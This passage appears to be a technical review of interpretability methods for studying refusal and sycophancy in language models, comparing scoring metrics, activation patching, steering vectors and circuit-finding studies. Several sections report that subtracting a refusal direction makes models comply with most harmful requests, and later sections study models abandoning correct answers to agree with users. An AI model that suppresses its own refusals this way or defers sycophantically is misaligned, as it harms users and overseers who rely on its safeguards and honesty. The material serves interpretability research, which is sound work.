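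Another option is to sort the prompts by whether the model refused them. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average activation on prompts that the model answered from the average on prompts that it refused. This targets the behaviour more directly, but the refused prompts are probably still more harmful on average than the answered ones. The study also had to measure activations at a different position in each model, using the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B.

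Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including cases where the model lacks a capability or the request is too vague. The directions differed, and those for safety and content policy were closer to one another than to the rest. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refusal directions were fairly similar across categories of risk, since all of their categories concerned harm. Steering along any of the 11 directions still gave much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much. Requests that are impossible or too vague might make useful pairs with answerable ones, because a model can refuse them for reasons unrelated to harm. But the two kinds of request would still differ in some other way, and the model may refuse impossible or vague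 requests through a different mechanism from the one it uses for dangerous requests.

### Why one pair of words fails

The usual score needs one token for refusal and one for compliance. But "I can't" and "I can help" begin with the same word, and a refusal can also begin with "Sorry", "Unfortunately" or "As an AI". Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, and consider two patches:

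| | Unpatched | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with "I" | 80% ("I can't") | 80% ("I can help") | 92% ("I can't") |
| Begins with "Sorry" and refuses | 15% | 15% | 3% |
| Begins with "Sure" and complies | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Logit of "Sorry" minus logit of "Sure" | 1.10 | 1.10 | −0.51 |
| Answers that refuse | 95% | 15% | 95% |

Patch A turns most refusals into offers of help without changing the score, while patch B reverses the score's sign even though it only changes how the model words its refusals.

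Arditi and colleagues' score allows for the variety of openings. It adds up the probabilities of a set of tokens that often begin refusals and compares the total with everything else:

score = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is the total probability of the refusal openings. If the set contains "I" and "Sorry", P is 0.95 in all three columns and the score is always 2.94. That is right for patch B, since the model refuses as often as before, but the score still doesn't detect patch A. Leaving "I" out doesn't help, because the unpatched score is then −1.73, as if the model mostly complied, and patch B lowers it to −3.48. The set also has to be chosen for each model, because models phrase refusals differently.

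*Refusal mechanisms* compared "Sorry" with "Sure" as the first word of Llama-2-7b-chat's answer, but most of the patched answers it printed began with "I". Patching the six heads into the pie prompt produced an answer that began "I'm happy to help", then warned that it could not give a recipe with illegal ingredients such as drugs, then started listing kinds of pie. With the heads' contributions doubled, the model said that it could not fulfil the request, then gave general tips for making pies. Both answers begin with "I", so the first word doesn't distinguish them or show that each mixes help with refusal. The first word also may not show partial compliance, where a model answers the safe half of a request and declines the rest.

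When a model reasons before answering, its first token usually opens a block of reasoning, whatever the request, so that token doesn't show whether the model will refuse. A researcher can delete the reasoning and score the first word of the answer, but then the model is answering without having reasoned. If the researcher keeps the reasoning as fixed text, it may already contain the decision, and patching the prompt can't change that text. Scoring every token of a refusal would solve some of the problems with scoring only the first word, but not the problem of how to handle the reasoning.

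Requiring a single-letter answer would give a clean score, but it can also make the model refuse less than it does when it can answer freely, as the title of *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* indicates. That study used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

### A comparison of three training methods

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (*Beyond Shallow Alignment*, 2026) used pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to test whether the way a model learns to refuse affects the components that carry out the refusal. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to imitate example answers. Ra-SFT, the reasoning version, adds written reasoning before each safety decision. ORPO, a preference method, trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

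For patching, they took 256 pairs of prompts from Arditi and colleagues and copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one. The score was the logit of the most probable refusal token minus the logit of the most probable compliance token, normalised so that 1 means the patched run matched the harmless prompt's score. Components with a positive effect therefore support refusal, and those with a negative effect work against it.

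They first patched whole layers and kept the five with the largest effects. Within those layers they used attribution patching to pick out attention heads, then measured the chosen heads and the MLPs exactly. The strongest effects differed by model and by method:

| Model | SFT | Ra-SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Head 25 in layer 30 (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 (+0.90) | Spread over several MLPs |
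| Gemma-2-9B | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLP in layer 39 (−0.44) | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs (positive) | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal computation. The table gives this some support, because the Ra-SFT column stands out in Gemma and Qwen. But the score is hardest to interpret for Ra-SFT. The Gemma and Qwen versions always wrote a block of reasoning first, which Nguyen and colleagues had to remove to tell refusals from compliant answers. The Llama version wrote one for only some prompts. Part of the difference between the columns could come from how the score treats the reasoning.

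In all the models, the largest layer effects were late in the network. This is partly to be expected for any behaviour, because late activations at the last position nearly determine the next token. Nguyen and colleagues left early layers out of the search for components, reasoning that effects there would reflect ideas of harmfulness learned in pre-training. This reduces the confound, but the resulting circuits therefore cover only the last part of the process.

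They also steered the models towards refusal and measured how often harmful requests still succeeded, judging by the content of the responses. In Gemma trained with reasoning, steering the five layers with the largest patching effects cut the success rate by 5.8 percentage points. Steering the five layers where the refusal direction was largest, most of them earlier, cut it by 18.8 points. The corresponding reductions were 4.6 and 8 points for Gemma with SFT, and 10.8 and 28.2 points for Qwen with SFT. So the layers that most affected the first word were not the best places to change the whole response. The patching results can still be correct, since a vector added earlier has more layers left to act through, but the comparison suggests that a first-word score is a poor guide to where an intervention would work.

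Nguyen and colleagues tried to check head 25 directly by steering it in the SFT version of Llama, but the model only repeated a single token or the question, so they could not measure the head's effect on refusal.

The fifth assumption, that the model reliably treats the two prompts differently, was also a problem. Between two runs of the ORPO version of Gemma with the same settings, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such changes can affect the normalised effects, which depend on the gap between the two scores. When they resampled the prompts, that model's ranking of components was the least stable of the nine, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (1 would mean identical rankings), compared with 0.93 for Gemma trained with reasoning.

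### Matching the topic

Pairing a harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic removes more of the unwanted differences. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) used pairs that share a topic and style but differ in whether the model should refuse. They covered five categories (crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content) and tested six Llama and Gemma models.

Their score doesn't depend on a single pair of tokens. They built one reference distribution over next tokens from harmful requests with refusing openings, and another from benign requests with complying openings. The score is

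J = KL(refusal reference, model) − KL(compliance reference, model)

where KL is the KL divergence of the model's prediction from each reference. They describe a larger J as closer to refusal, but the formula as printed works the other way. If the model's prediction matches the refusal reference exactly, the first term is 0 and J is negative. The slip has no effect on their ranking, because they averaged the absolute values of the estimated effects. Absolute values have a cost of their own, though. A component that adds 0.5 on half the pairs and subtracts 0.5 on the other half gets an average of 0.5 instead of 0.

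Kasliwal and colleagues estimated the effects with integrated gradients and kept the top fraction of components in every layer. The resulting circuit involved less than 5% of the model's parameters, but the researchers chose the fraction, so the circuit's small size doesn't show that refusal is concentrated in a small part of the model. They looked only at the part of each MLP that writes back to the residual stream, so the circuit could not have included attention heads.

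To test the circuit, they trained only those parameters to strengthen refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of crime-related requests rose from 42.2% to 75.0%, while refusals of harmless requests barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.4%. After a similar edit to the whole model, the rates were 74.2% and 18.0%. Restricting the edit helped here, but this comparison doesn't show whether the choice of parameters mattered or only their small number.

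In some categories, the models refused too rarely to give much refusal to trace. Before the edit, the six models refused only 1.0 to 5.8% of the legal-category requests they were supposed to refuse. They answered both prompts in nearly every pair, so the differences between the runs were mostly not differences in refusal. After the edit, they refused 24.4 to 52.6%. This shows that training the selected parameters can produce refusals, but not that those parameters produced them before the edit.

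A benign prompt on the "same topic" can share a harmful prompt's structure or its words. For each harmful prompt in *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built five benign neighbours that keep its structure but change the aim, and five that reuse its harmful words in an innocent context. They used these neighbours to test whether steering methods, which they call activation patching, cause unwanted refusals. The neighbours could also serve as corrupted prompts. Patching with a neighbour that has the same structure would pick out a head that responds to the word "bomb", but patching with one that also mentions bombs would not. Both should pick out a head that responds to harmful intent. Canesse and colleagues judged whole responses because they think logit differences don't show whether an intervention blocks related harmful requests and spares similar benign ones.

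### Using the same request twice

To match the topic as closely as possible, a researcher can use the same request in both prompts, adding a refusing opening, such as "I'm sorry, but", to one copy and a complying opening, such as "Sure, here is", to the other. The request's topic, wording and harmfulness are then identical, and the prompts align if the two openings have the same number of tokens. Kasliwal and colleagues wrote more than 100 openings of each kind and paired harmful requests with both in their training stage.

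But patching between the pair can't show what the model worked out about the request while reading it, which is the part most researchers care about. In a transformer of this kind, an activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones. The two runs are therefore identical up to the end of the request, and patching any activation before that point has no effect. The patches can only trace how the model continues a refusal that the researcher has started.

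This may still be related to the model's own decision. Chua and colleagues compared refusing and harmful continuations of the same prompts, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens of each. In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting refusal direction was close to the one computed at the end of the prompt and nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness directions. So comparing continuations seems to detect something that exists before the answer begins. But similar directions don't prove that the same components produce them, so a researcher would have to test that by intervening on the prompt.

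### Tracing a refusal from a single prompt

Attribution graphs don't need a second, matched prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. The method approximates the model's MLPs with a large set of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For one prompt, it estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the logit of a chosen output token. These contributions form a network from the words of the prompt to that token.

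One prompt spelled out the word "bomb" in separate letters and asked how to make one. Claude refused in an answer that began with "I". The graph for that token showed features for the letters combining into a representation of "bomb". Patching between two prompts would not identify these intermediate steps, and it would also need a matching harmless prompt of the same length.

The graph still needs a target, which here was the word "I". Explaining why the model's first word was "I" does not quite explain why it refused, since an offer of help could begin the same way. A researcher could trace a later word, such as "not", but by then the earlier words of the refusal are part of the input. There is also no second prompt to cancel out features that favour "I" at the start of any answer, so the graph may include them, and the researcher has to decide which features belong to the refusal.

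The graphs are also partial. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* uses them to generate hypotheses, which the researchers then test by changing features inside the model and observing the output. For refusal, such a test needs a way to decide whether the changed answer is still a refusal.

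## Refusal and other styles of answer, scored over the whole text

A refusal can run to several sentences, and an answer in verse has no typical first word. A researcher can let the patched model write freely and have a person or another model judge the result, but doing this for hundreds of attention heads takes a lot of work and gives only a coarse result for each. Two methods from 2026 instead score the model's predictions over a response whose text is fixed in advance. Steering attribution patching uses one prompt, run with and without a steering vector. Generative causal mediation uses a pair of prompts and a whole response to each.

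### One prompt, with and without a steering vector

In Gemma 2 2B, adding the refusal direction to the residual stream raised refusals of harmless test requests from 1% to 100%, and subtracting it raised compliance with harmful ones from 0% to 80%. In steering attribution patching, the steered run serves as the clean run and the unsteered run as the corrupted one. Both runs use the same tokens, so every position lines up and nobody has to write a matching prompt.

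The method has five steps:

1. Let the model write a response to the request, either with the vector or without it.
2. Feed the request and this fixed response through the model twice, once with the vector added at every position and once without it.
3. At each position in the response, find the token that each run considers most probable. Skip the position if the two runs agree.
4. At the remaining positions, take the logit of the steered run's token minus the logit of the unsteered run's token.
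5. Average these differences.

Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe and the steered model answers "I cannot help with that". The logit differences might be as follows:

| Next token in the response | Steered run prefers | Unsteered run prefers | Steered score | Unsteered score | Patched score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | I | Sure | 3 | −5 | 2 |
| cannot | cannot | can | 4 | −2 | 3 |
| help | help | help | skipped | skipped | skipped |
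| with | with | with | skipped | skipped | skipped |
| that | that | bread | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 3 | −3 | 2 |

In the patched run, the connections in a proposed circuit carry their steered values and all the others carry their unsteered values. The circuit recovers (2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 83% of the effect of steering. A patch that turned "I cannot" into "I can" would lower the score in the second row, but it would not change a score based on the first word, because both phrases begin with "I".

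The average still includes differences that have little to do with refusal. In the last row, one run's top token is "that" and the other's is "bread", but the refusal has already begun by then. In Gemma, the two runs' top tokens differed at about 40,000 of 154,000 positions, and some of those differences were probably about wording or tone. The skipped positions may matter too, since a vector can make a token much more probable without changing which token is most probable.

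The researchers checked the score against one that uses the whole distribution over next tokens. This second score is the KL divergence of the patched run from the unsteered run, minus its divergence from the steered run, so it rises as the patched predictions approach the steered ones. The two scores produced circuits that were about equally faithful. This suggests that comparing only two tokens at each position loses little, though both scores are affected by changes in wording.

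To find the circuit, the researchers used integrated gradients to estimate the effect of each connection. The intermediate points are easy to construct because the runs differ only in the vector. Five steps, for example, could use 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the vector.

### The circuit that carries the steering

The researchers ranked the connections by estimated effect and looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the effect of steering:

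| Model | Layer where the vector enters | Connections from that layer on | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%, so the ranking found connections that matter for steering. The percentages only cover the part of the model after the vector is added, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical before that point and patching there has no effect. The circuit therefore leaves out everything the model does in earlier layers to recognise a dangerous request and produce the refusal signal that steering supplies from outside.

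The later part of the circuit might still be the route that ordinary refusals take. One piece of evidence comes from three steering vectors: the refusal direction, a vector trained to make desired responses more probable, and a vector trained to favour desired responses over undesired ones. In Gemma and Llama, a circuit found with one vector recovered most of the effect of the others. If each vector worked through a different quirk of the network, the circuits should not have been interchangeable.

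But the three vectors were not independent. The researchers added all of them at the same layer of a given model. They had also used the refusal direction to produce the examples of the model complying with harmful requests on which the two trained vectors were trained. A circuit found from unsteered harmful and harmless requests would be a better comparison. Another test would be to noise the circuit's connections on unsteered harmful requests and see whether the refusals disappear.

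The researchers also patched the model while it was writing. An attention head computes scores that determine which positions it reads, and values that determine what it copies from them. To test the scores, the researchers ran the model without steering on the text so far and saved its attention weights. They then ran it with steering on the same text, substituted the saved weights, and generated the next token. They repeated this for every token, so the two runs always had the same text even though nobody had fixed the response in advance.

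Freezing the attention weights this way reduced the effect of steering by only 8.8% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. For example, steered Llama complied with 85% of harmful requests. This fell to 70% with the attention weights frozen and to 25% with the values frozen.

This result probably depends on how the vector is added. Steering adds the same vector at every position, and a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head picks up roughly the same amount of the vector wherever it attends. In an ordinary refusal, the word "bomb" appears at only one position, and some head has to read from it. Attention scores could matter much more there, even if the later layers produce the refusal in the same way.

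Another experiment suggests that causing a refusal and preventing one may work differently. The researchers kept only the numbers in a steering vector with the largest estimated influence on the score and set the rest to zero. In Llama, this left 9 of the refusal direction's 3,072 numbers. Subtracting this reduced vector still made the model comply with 82.7% of the harmful requests in one test set, compared with 87.2% for the full vector. But adding it caused few refusals, and the model answered 95.5% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the full vector.

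The main circuits came from a dataset that mixed both directions of steering. Rai and colleagues found with addition and boxes that a circuit from a mixed dataset can be faithful even when its parts do different jobs. Circuits found separately from each of the four kinds of data (harmful and harmless requests, with steered and unsteered responses) mostly performed well too. High faithfulness on each kind is reassuring, but the reduced vector shows that preventing refusals can require much less than causing them.

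The choice of examples also limits the result. The researchers kept only requests for which steering changed the answer, because otherwise there would be no effect to trace. For Gemma and the refusal direction, that left 80 harmful and 99 harmless requests. This selection excluded the harmful requests that Gemma still refused under steering, which are the most likely place to find a second route to refusal.

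Response length also affects what the average measures. Refusals are usually short, and they made up only about 10% of the positions in Llama's data. If every position counts equally, the score mostly reflects how the model continues an answer that already complies. The researchers got better results when they trained their vectors on the first 64 tokens of a response than on all 512, which they think is because refusal usually appears early. Scoring the whole text includes an early decision to refuse, but hundreds of later words can outweigh it in the average.

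### Two prompts and two whole responses

Generative causal mediation (GCM) is meant for behaviours that a researcher can turn on by changing the prompt. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, tested it on refusal, sycophancy and writing in verse. Each task used 50 pairs of prompts that differ at one token position:

| Task | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt |
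|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Asks for instructions to plant a flower | Asks for instructions to plant a bomb |
| Sycophancy | Asks for criticism of a haiku the user loves | Asks for criticism of a haiku the user hates |
| Verse | Tells the model to respond in prose | Tells the model to respond in verse |

The model first answers both prompts, always choosing the most probable next token. This gives an original response and a contrasting one, such as a paragraph about truth and a poem about truth. The researchers then run the model on the original prompt, replace the output of one attention head with its value from the contrasting prompt, and use teacher forcing to score both responses:

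score = log P(contrasting response) − log P(original response)

Both probabilities come from the patched run on the original prompt and cover the whole response, so the score doesn't depend on either answer starting with a characteristic word. The researchers average the score over the 50 pairs, rank the heads, and select the top few per cent for steering.

An invented example with four runs shows how the ranking works:

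| Run | Log-probability of the verse | Log-probability of the prose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | −60 | −20 | −40 |
| Head A patched | −50 | −22 | −28 |
| Head B patched | −70 | −30 | −40 |
| Head C patched | −62 | −40 | −22 |

Patching head A makes the verse more probable and raises the score by 12. Patching head B makes both responses less probable by the same amount, so the score stays at −40. The formula doesn't subtract the unpatched run's score, but that score is the same for every head, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

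Head C has the highest score even though patching it makes the verse slightly less probable, because patching lowers the prose's log-probability more. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this false positive for logit differences, and it may be more common with whole responses. The prose is the model's preferred answer to the original prompt, so almost any disruption to the model will make it less probable, while the verse is already improbable and its log-probability may fall less. Reporting the two log-probabilities separately would reveal such cases.

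Length can produce the same error. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens, a helpful answer has 300, and a patch lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.05. The refusal loses 1.5 and the helpful answer loses 15, so the score rises by 13.5 although the patch treats all tokens alike. Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens would fix this example, but it would give less weight to a few decisive words in a long answer.

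Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tried two variants that take less compute. One replaces exact patching with attribution patching. The other sets each head's output to zero, so it doesn't use activations from the contrasting prompt, though it still needs the contrasting response for the score.

### How well the selected heads steer the model

To compare these rankings, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the selected heads in Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-13B and SOLAR-10.7B using three methods. Difference-in-means steering adds the average difference between a head's activations on the contrasting and original prompts. Mean steering replaces the head's activation with its average on the contrasting prompts. ReFT trains a small adjustment to each head's activation so that the model produces the contrasting response.

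They multiplied the steering vectors by factors from 1 to 10 and tried steering twelve proportions of the heads, from 1% to 100%. With five ways of choosing heads, this made 16,200 settings, each tested on 50 prompts. Another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it received the highest mark for the intended behaviour, for fluency and for relevance. On average, these judgements matched a human evaluator's 87% of the time.

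One baseline chooses heads at random. The other, inference-time intervention (ITI), trains a linear classifier, or probe, on each head's activations to tell the two kinds of response apart, then ranks heads by their probes' accuracy. A probe can succeed using information that the rest of the model does not use, such as the information in the unconnected first unit of Makelov and colleagues' small network.

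Over all settings, the average success rate was 0.40 for both activation patching and attribution patching, 0.34 for the probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for zeroed heads. The results for difference-in-means steering, averaged over the three models, show how much the tasks differed:

| Task | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Zeroed heads | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
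| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Sycophancy | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Verse | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Patching had a clear advantage on refusal and verse, but on sycophancy random heads came fairly close. In Qwen, steering a random 3% of the heads reached 100% success only at the highest factor, 10, but a random 5% reached it at every factor from 7 to 10. Success on sycophancy is therefore weak evidence of which heads matter.

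These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong to work, so they measure how well a choice of heads works across settings more than how well it works at its best setting. The two differ a lot for refusal in Qwen. With 5% of the heads and a factor of 6, activation patching succeeded 90% of the time, the probes 40% and random heads 12%. But a random 10% of the heads reached 94% at a factor of 8, slightly above activation patching's best result with 10% of the heads or fewer.

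For verse, activation patching's best rate with at most 10% of Qwen's heads was 82%. Most random sets of heads did poorly, and draws of 4% and 5% never succeeded at any strength. But one random draw of 6% reached 98% at a factor of 10, better than the top-ranked heads.

An earlier workshop paper by the same researchers, *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, reported that all three of their variants consistently beat the probes and random selection. In the later tests, however, zeroing heads did no better than random selection on average. This fits the concern about damage, since setting a head to zero can make the original response less probable but brings in no information from the contrasting prompt.

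*CausalDetox* (2026) used a causal criterion to choose heads for making Llama-3-8B less toxic, and compared them with heads chosen by ITI. Human raters judged 60 generated texts under each condition. Toxicity fell by 23.3% with the causally chosen heads and by 15.4% with ITI. The sample is small, but this comparison also favours choosing heads by their effects over choosing them by what a probe can read from them.

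### Steering success as evidence of a mechanism

Good steering results don't show that the selected heads normally produce the behaviour. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) cites Makelov and colleagues for this distinction between changing a model's behaviour and correctly explaining it. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' results give several reasons to make the distinction.

The most informative results may be those at a factor of 1. There, difference-in-means steering adds exactly the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt. If a small group of heads normally carried the behaviour, adding that difference to those heads should often be enough. In Qwen, the success rates at this strength were:

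| Heads steered | Refusal | Sycophancy | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by activation patching | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Random 10% | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Top 50% by activation patching | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Random 50% | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| All heads | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The ranking is informative, especially for verse, where the top half of the heads succeeded 46% of the time and a random half almost never did. But with vectors of normal size, the top 10% alone rarely caused a refusal and never produced verse. They needed vectors several times larger, which may compensate for the many heads left out but may also put the model in a state that no prompt would produce.

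These figures don't completely rule out a small mechanism. Only answers with the highest marks count as successes, so a patch that takes the model halfway to a refusal scores zero. Averaging over prompts may also blur what each head does on a given request. A continuous measure would show how much the top heads contribute. Researchers could, for example, patch all of them together without enlarging their activations, then measure what share of the change in GCM's own score they recover. Success at steering can't replace this test of faithfulness.

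The best choice of heads also depended on the steering method. For verse in Qwen, activation patching scored 0.28 against the probes' 0.17 with difference-in-means steering, but 0.20 against their 0.45 with mean steering. The order reversed in the same way in SOLAR. Over 18 comparisons with the baselines, at least one GCM variant was significantly better in 94% with difference-in-means steering, 78% with mean steering and 44% with ReFT. A model's mechanism for writing verse doesn't change with the steering method, so these differences must partly reflect which heads respond well to each method.

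The contrast between the prompts may also fail to isolate sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, the model criticises the haiku more when the user says that they hate it. Copying activations from that run makes the model more critical of a haiku the user loves, which the researchers call a reduction in sycophancy. But a model that behaves as though the user disliked the poem may still be deferring to the user. The score would rise whether the heads carry the user's opinion, the decision to agree with it, or simply a critical tone.

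Results on new data are consistent with this concern. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues took the best GCM variant for each model and task and tested it on other datasets. Sycophancy had been the easiest behaviour to steer, but it transferred worst, with success rates of 10 to 30%. The new sycophancy prompts contained experts' opinions rather than a user's feelings about a haiku. Refusal reached 40 to 80% and verse 20 to 80%, depending on the model.

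Sankaranarayanan and colleagues recognise that steering all the heads sometimes works as well as steering a selected few. They expect selection to matter more for harder goals, such as controlling several behaviours at once. That seems plausible, since steering them all is more likely to disturb other behaviours. The evidence from their three tasks supports GCM as a way to find good heads to steer, but gives weaker support to the claim that the model normally uses those heads to produce the behaviour.

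### Reward models already produce a score

Choosing a score is easier with a reward model, which developers use to rate a language model's responses while training it. They often fit the reward model to people's choices between two responses. It reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, so researchers don't have to choose two answer tokens or decide where in the response to look. In the simplest design, that number is a weighted sum of the residual stream at the last token, plus a constant.

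The training data also supplies pairs. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying reward models, treats the preferred response as the clean input and the rejected response as the corrupted one. Noising and denoising work as they do in the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example, except that the score is the reward instead of the logit difference.

The pairs are much less closely matched, though. Suppose the preferred response has 60 tokens and the rejected one has 40. Only the first 40 positions exist in both, so patching is limited to those. The last 20 tokens of the longer response keep their own activations, including at the position where the reward model computes the reward. Cutting the longer response to 40 tokens would make the lengths equal, but the reward model would then be rating an unfinished answer.

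Even within the shared part, the tokens at a given position may be unrelated. The tenth word might be "because" in one response and "Paris" in the other. The responses may also differ in accuracy, tone, length and formatting all at once. A researcher could isolate one of these differences by editing a single word in an otherwise identical response, such as changing a correct city to a wrong one. Length can't be isolated this way, because responses of different lengths can't match token for token.

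Nadaf tested two reward models based on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 695 preference pairs for each. He ranked components by their direct contribution to the reward, which is easy to calculate because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and by the effect of patching them. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 in Skywork-Reward and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a component's direct contribution was not a useful guide to the effect of patching it.

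Nadaf suggests that other pathways may compensate for a patched component, as backup heads do in indirect object identification. A component can also affect the reward through later layers, which its direct contribution doesn't include. Poorly matched responses might add to the disagreement, because a patch can disrupt the computation by inserting activations from unrelated words. His library checks for this by measuring how far a patched activation lies from those in normal runs and flagging every patch that falls far outside the usual range. It classes a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is small and pernicious if large, since a large effect may come from activating an unrelated circuit.

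A single output number can also combine several judgements. ArmoRM rates a response on 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt. By default, the library averages the 19 residual-stream directions for these objectives, though it can also analyse them separately. If a patch raised one objective and lowered another by the same amount, the average would hide both changes.

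## Sycophancy, reduced to a factual question with a known answer

A sycophantic model may flatter users, soften its criticism, endorse their opinions or give up a correct answer when they disagree. Generative causal mediation studied sycophancy using whole responses to a haiku. Other researchers study only the case where a model knows the answer to a question but switches to a wrong one that the user suggests. They can then measure the logit difference between the token for the right answer and the token for the user's answer.

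### Building the pair

An example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options (A) Melbourne, (B) Sydney, (C) Perth and (D) Canberra. The prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token should be a letter. The score is the logit of "D" minus the logit of "B". To apply pressure, the researcher adds "I believe the answer is (B)" to the user's message. The comparison prompt can omit this sentence or replace "(B)" with "(D)".

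Whether the two prompts differ by an added sentence or a swapped letter, the answer comes at one known position, and two known tokens stand for the alternatives. Swapping one letter for another keeps the prompts matched token for token, but adding a sentence shifts every token after it, so researchers usually patch only at the end of the prompt, where the two texts are the same again.

Both comparisons change more than one feature. Adding the opinion also adds another mention of "B", which might make the model more likely to answer "B" regardless of who wrote it. Swapping the letter changes both what the user thinks and whether the user is right. The remaining assumption is that the model answers the two prompts differently. This holds only for questions that the model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user suggests a wrong answer, so researchers have to find those questions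 first.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used another version, which asks the model to judge the opinion: "I believe the answer to 'What is the capital of Australia?' is Sydney. Am I correct?" The comparison prompt says "Canberra", and the score compares agreement with disagreement. The prompts align if the two names have the same number of tokens. But this pair measures something else, as the answers of two imaginary models show:

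| Prompts compared | Model that is always correct | Model that always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion / user says (B) | D / D | D / B |
| User says (D) / user says (B) | D / D | D / B |
| "Canberra. Am I correct?" / "Sydney. Am I correct?" | Yes / No | Yes / Yes |

Patching can only trace what differs between two runs. With the multiple-choice pairs, the gap between runs is large in the model that always agrees, so patching can show how the opinion changes the answer. With the "Am I correct?" pair, the gap is large in the model that is always correct, so patching mainly shows how a model tells a right opinion from a wrong one, not why it agrees with a wrong one.

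### Heads that carry the opinion

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, compared multiple-choice questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user. Seven models of around 7 billion parameters chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then patched one late layer in two of the models, in both directions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, copying the activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it cut agreement by 36%. The reverse patch raised agreement to 47%, about as high as when the prompt included an opinion (46 to 49% in versions where the user also claimed some level of expertise).

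Wang, Li and colleagues patched layer 32, the last in that model, where copying the activation would change the answer whatever the mechanism. The experiment therefore doesn't show where the opinion took effect. To find out where, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to the residual stream at earlier layers. The preferences with and without the opinion separated at around layers 16 to 19. But the logit lens only detects information that is already in the form of an answer.

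Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, patched every layer. Besides a plain run and a "deceptive" run with a wrong opinion, they used a label-swapped run as a control. Its prompt contains no opinion, but two options exchange letters, so Canberra becomes (B) and Sydney becomes (D). The model should now answer "B" because that is correct. A component that only helps to output the chosen letter should matter in both the deceptive and the label-swapped run, while one that carries the user's opinion should matter only in the deceptive run.

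They started with 2,476 science, medicine and engineering questions. They kept those that the model answered correctly, still answered correctly after every swap of labels or contents, and answered wrongly when the user suggested at least one of the wrong options. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32.8% of the questions that met the first two conditions also met the third. For each question, they used the wrong option that swayed the model most when suggested. The model was therefore sycophantic on every question in the patching experiments.

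They copied the residual stream at the last token from the plain run into each of the other runs. In the label-swapped run, patching had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. In the deceptive run, the effect began to rise around layer 12. Some information about the opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model's answer is settled, in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

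Patching single heads gave a similar split. From layer 17 on, a head's effect in one comparison strongly predicted its effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85). In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Chen and colleagues call these opinion heads. They replaced the outputs of the strongest ones together and counted how often the model still gave the user's answer:

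| Model | Opinion heads patched | Sycophantic answers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 13.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | 18.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 23.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 13.1% |

Agreement is the behaviour under study, so the run with the opinion is the clean run and these patches are noising. They show that agreement on most of these questions depends on the opinion heads. Copying the same heads' activations from the run with the opinion into the run without it would test whether those heads are enough to cause agreement.

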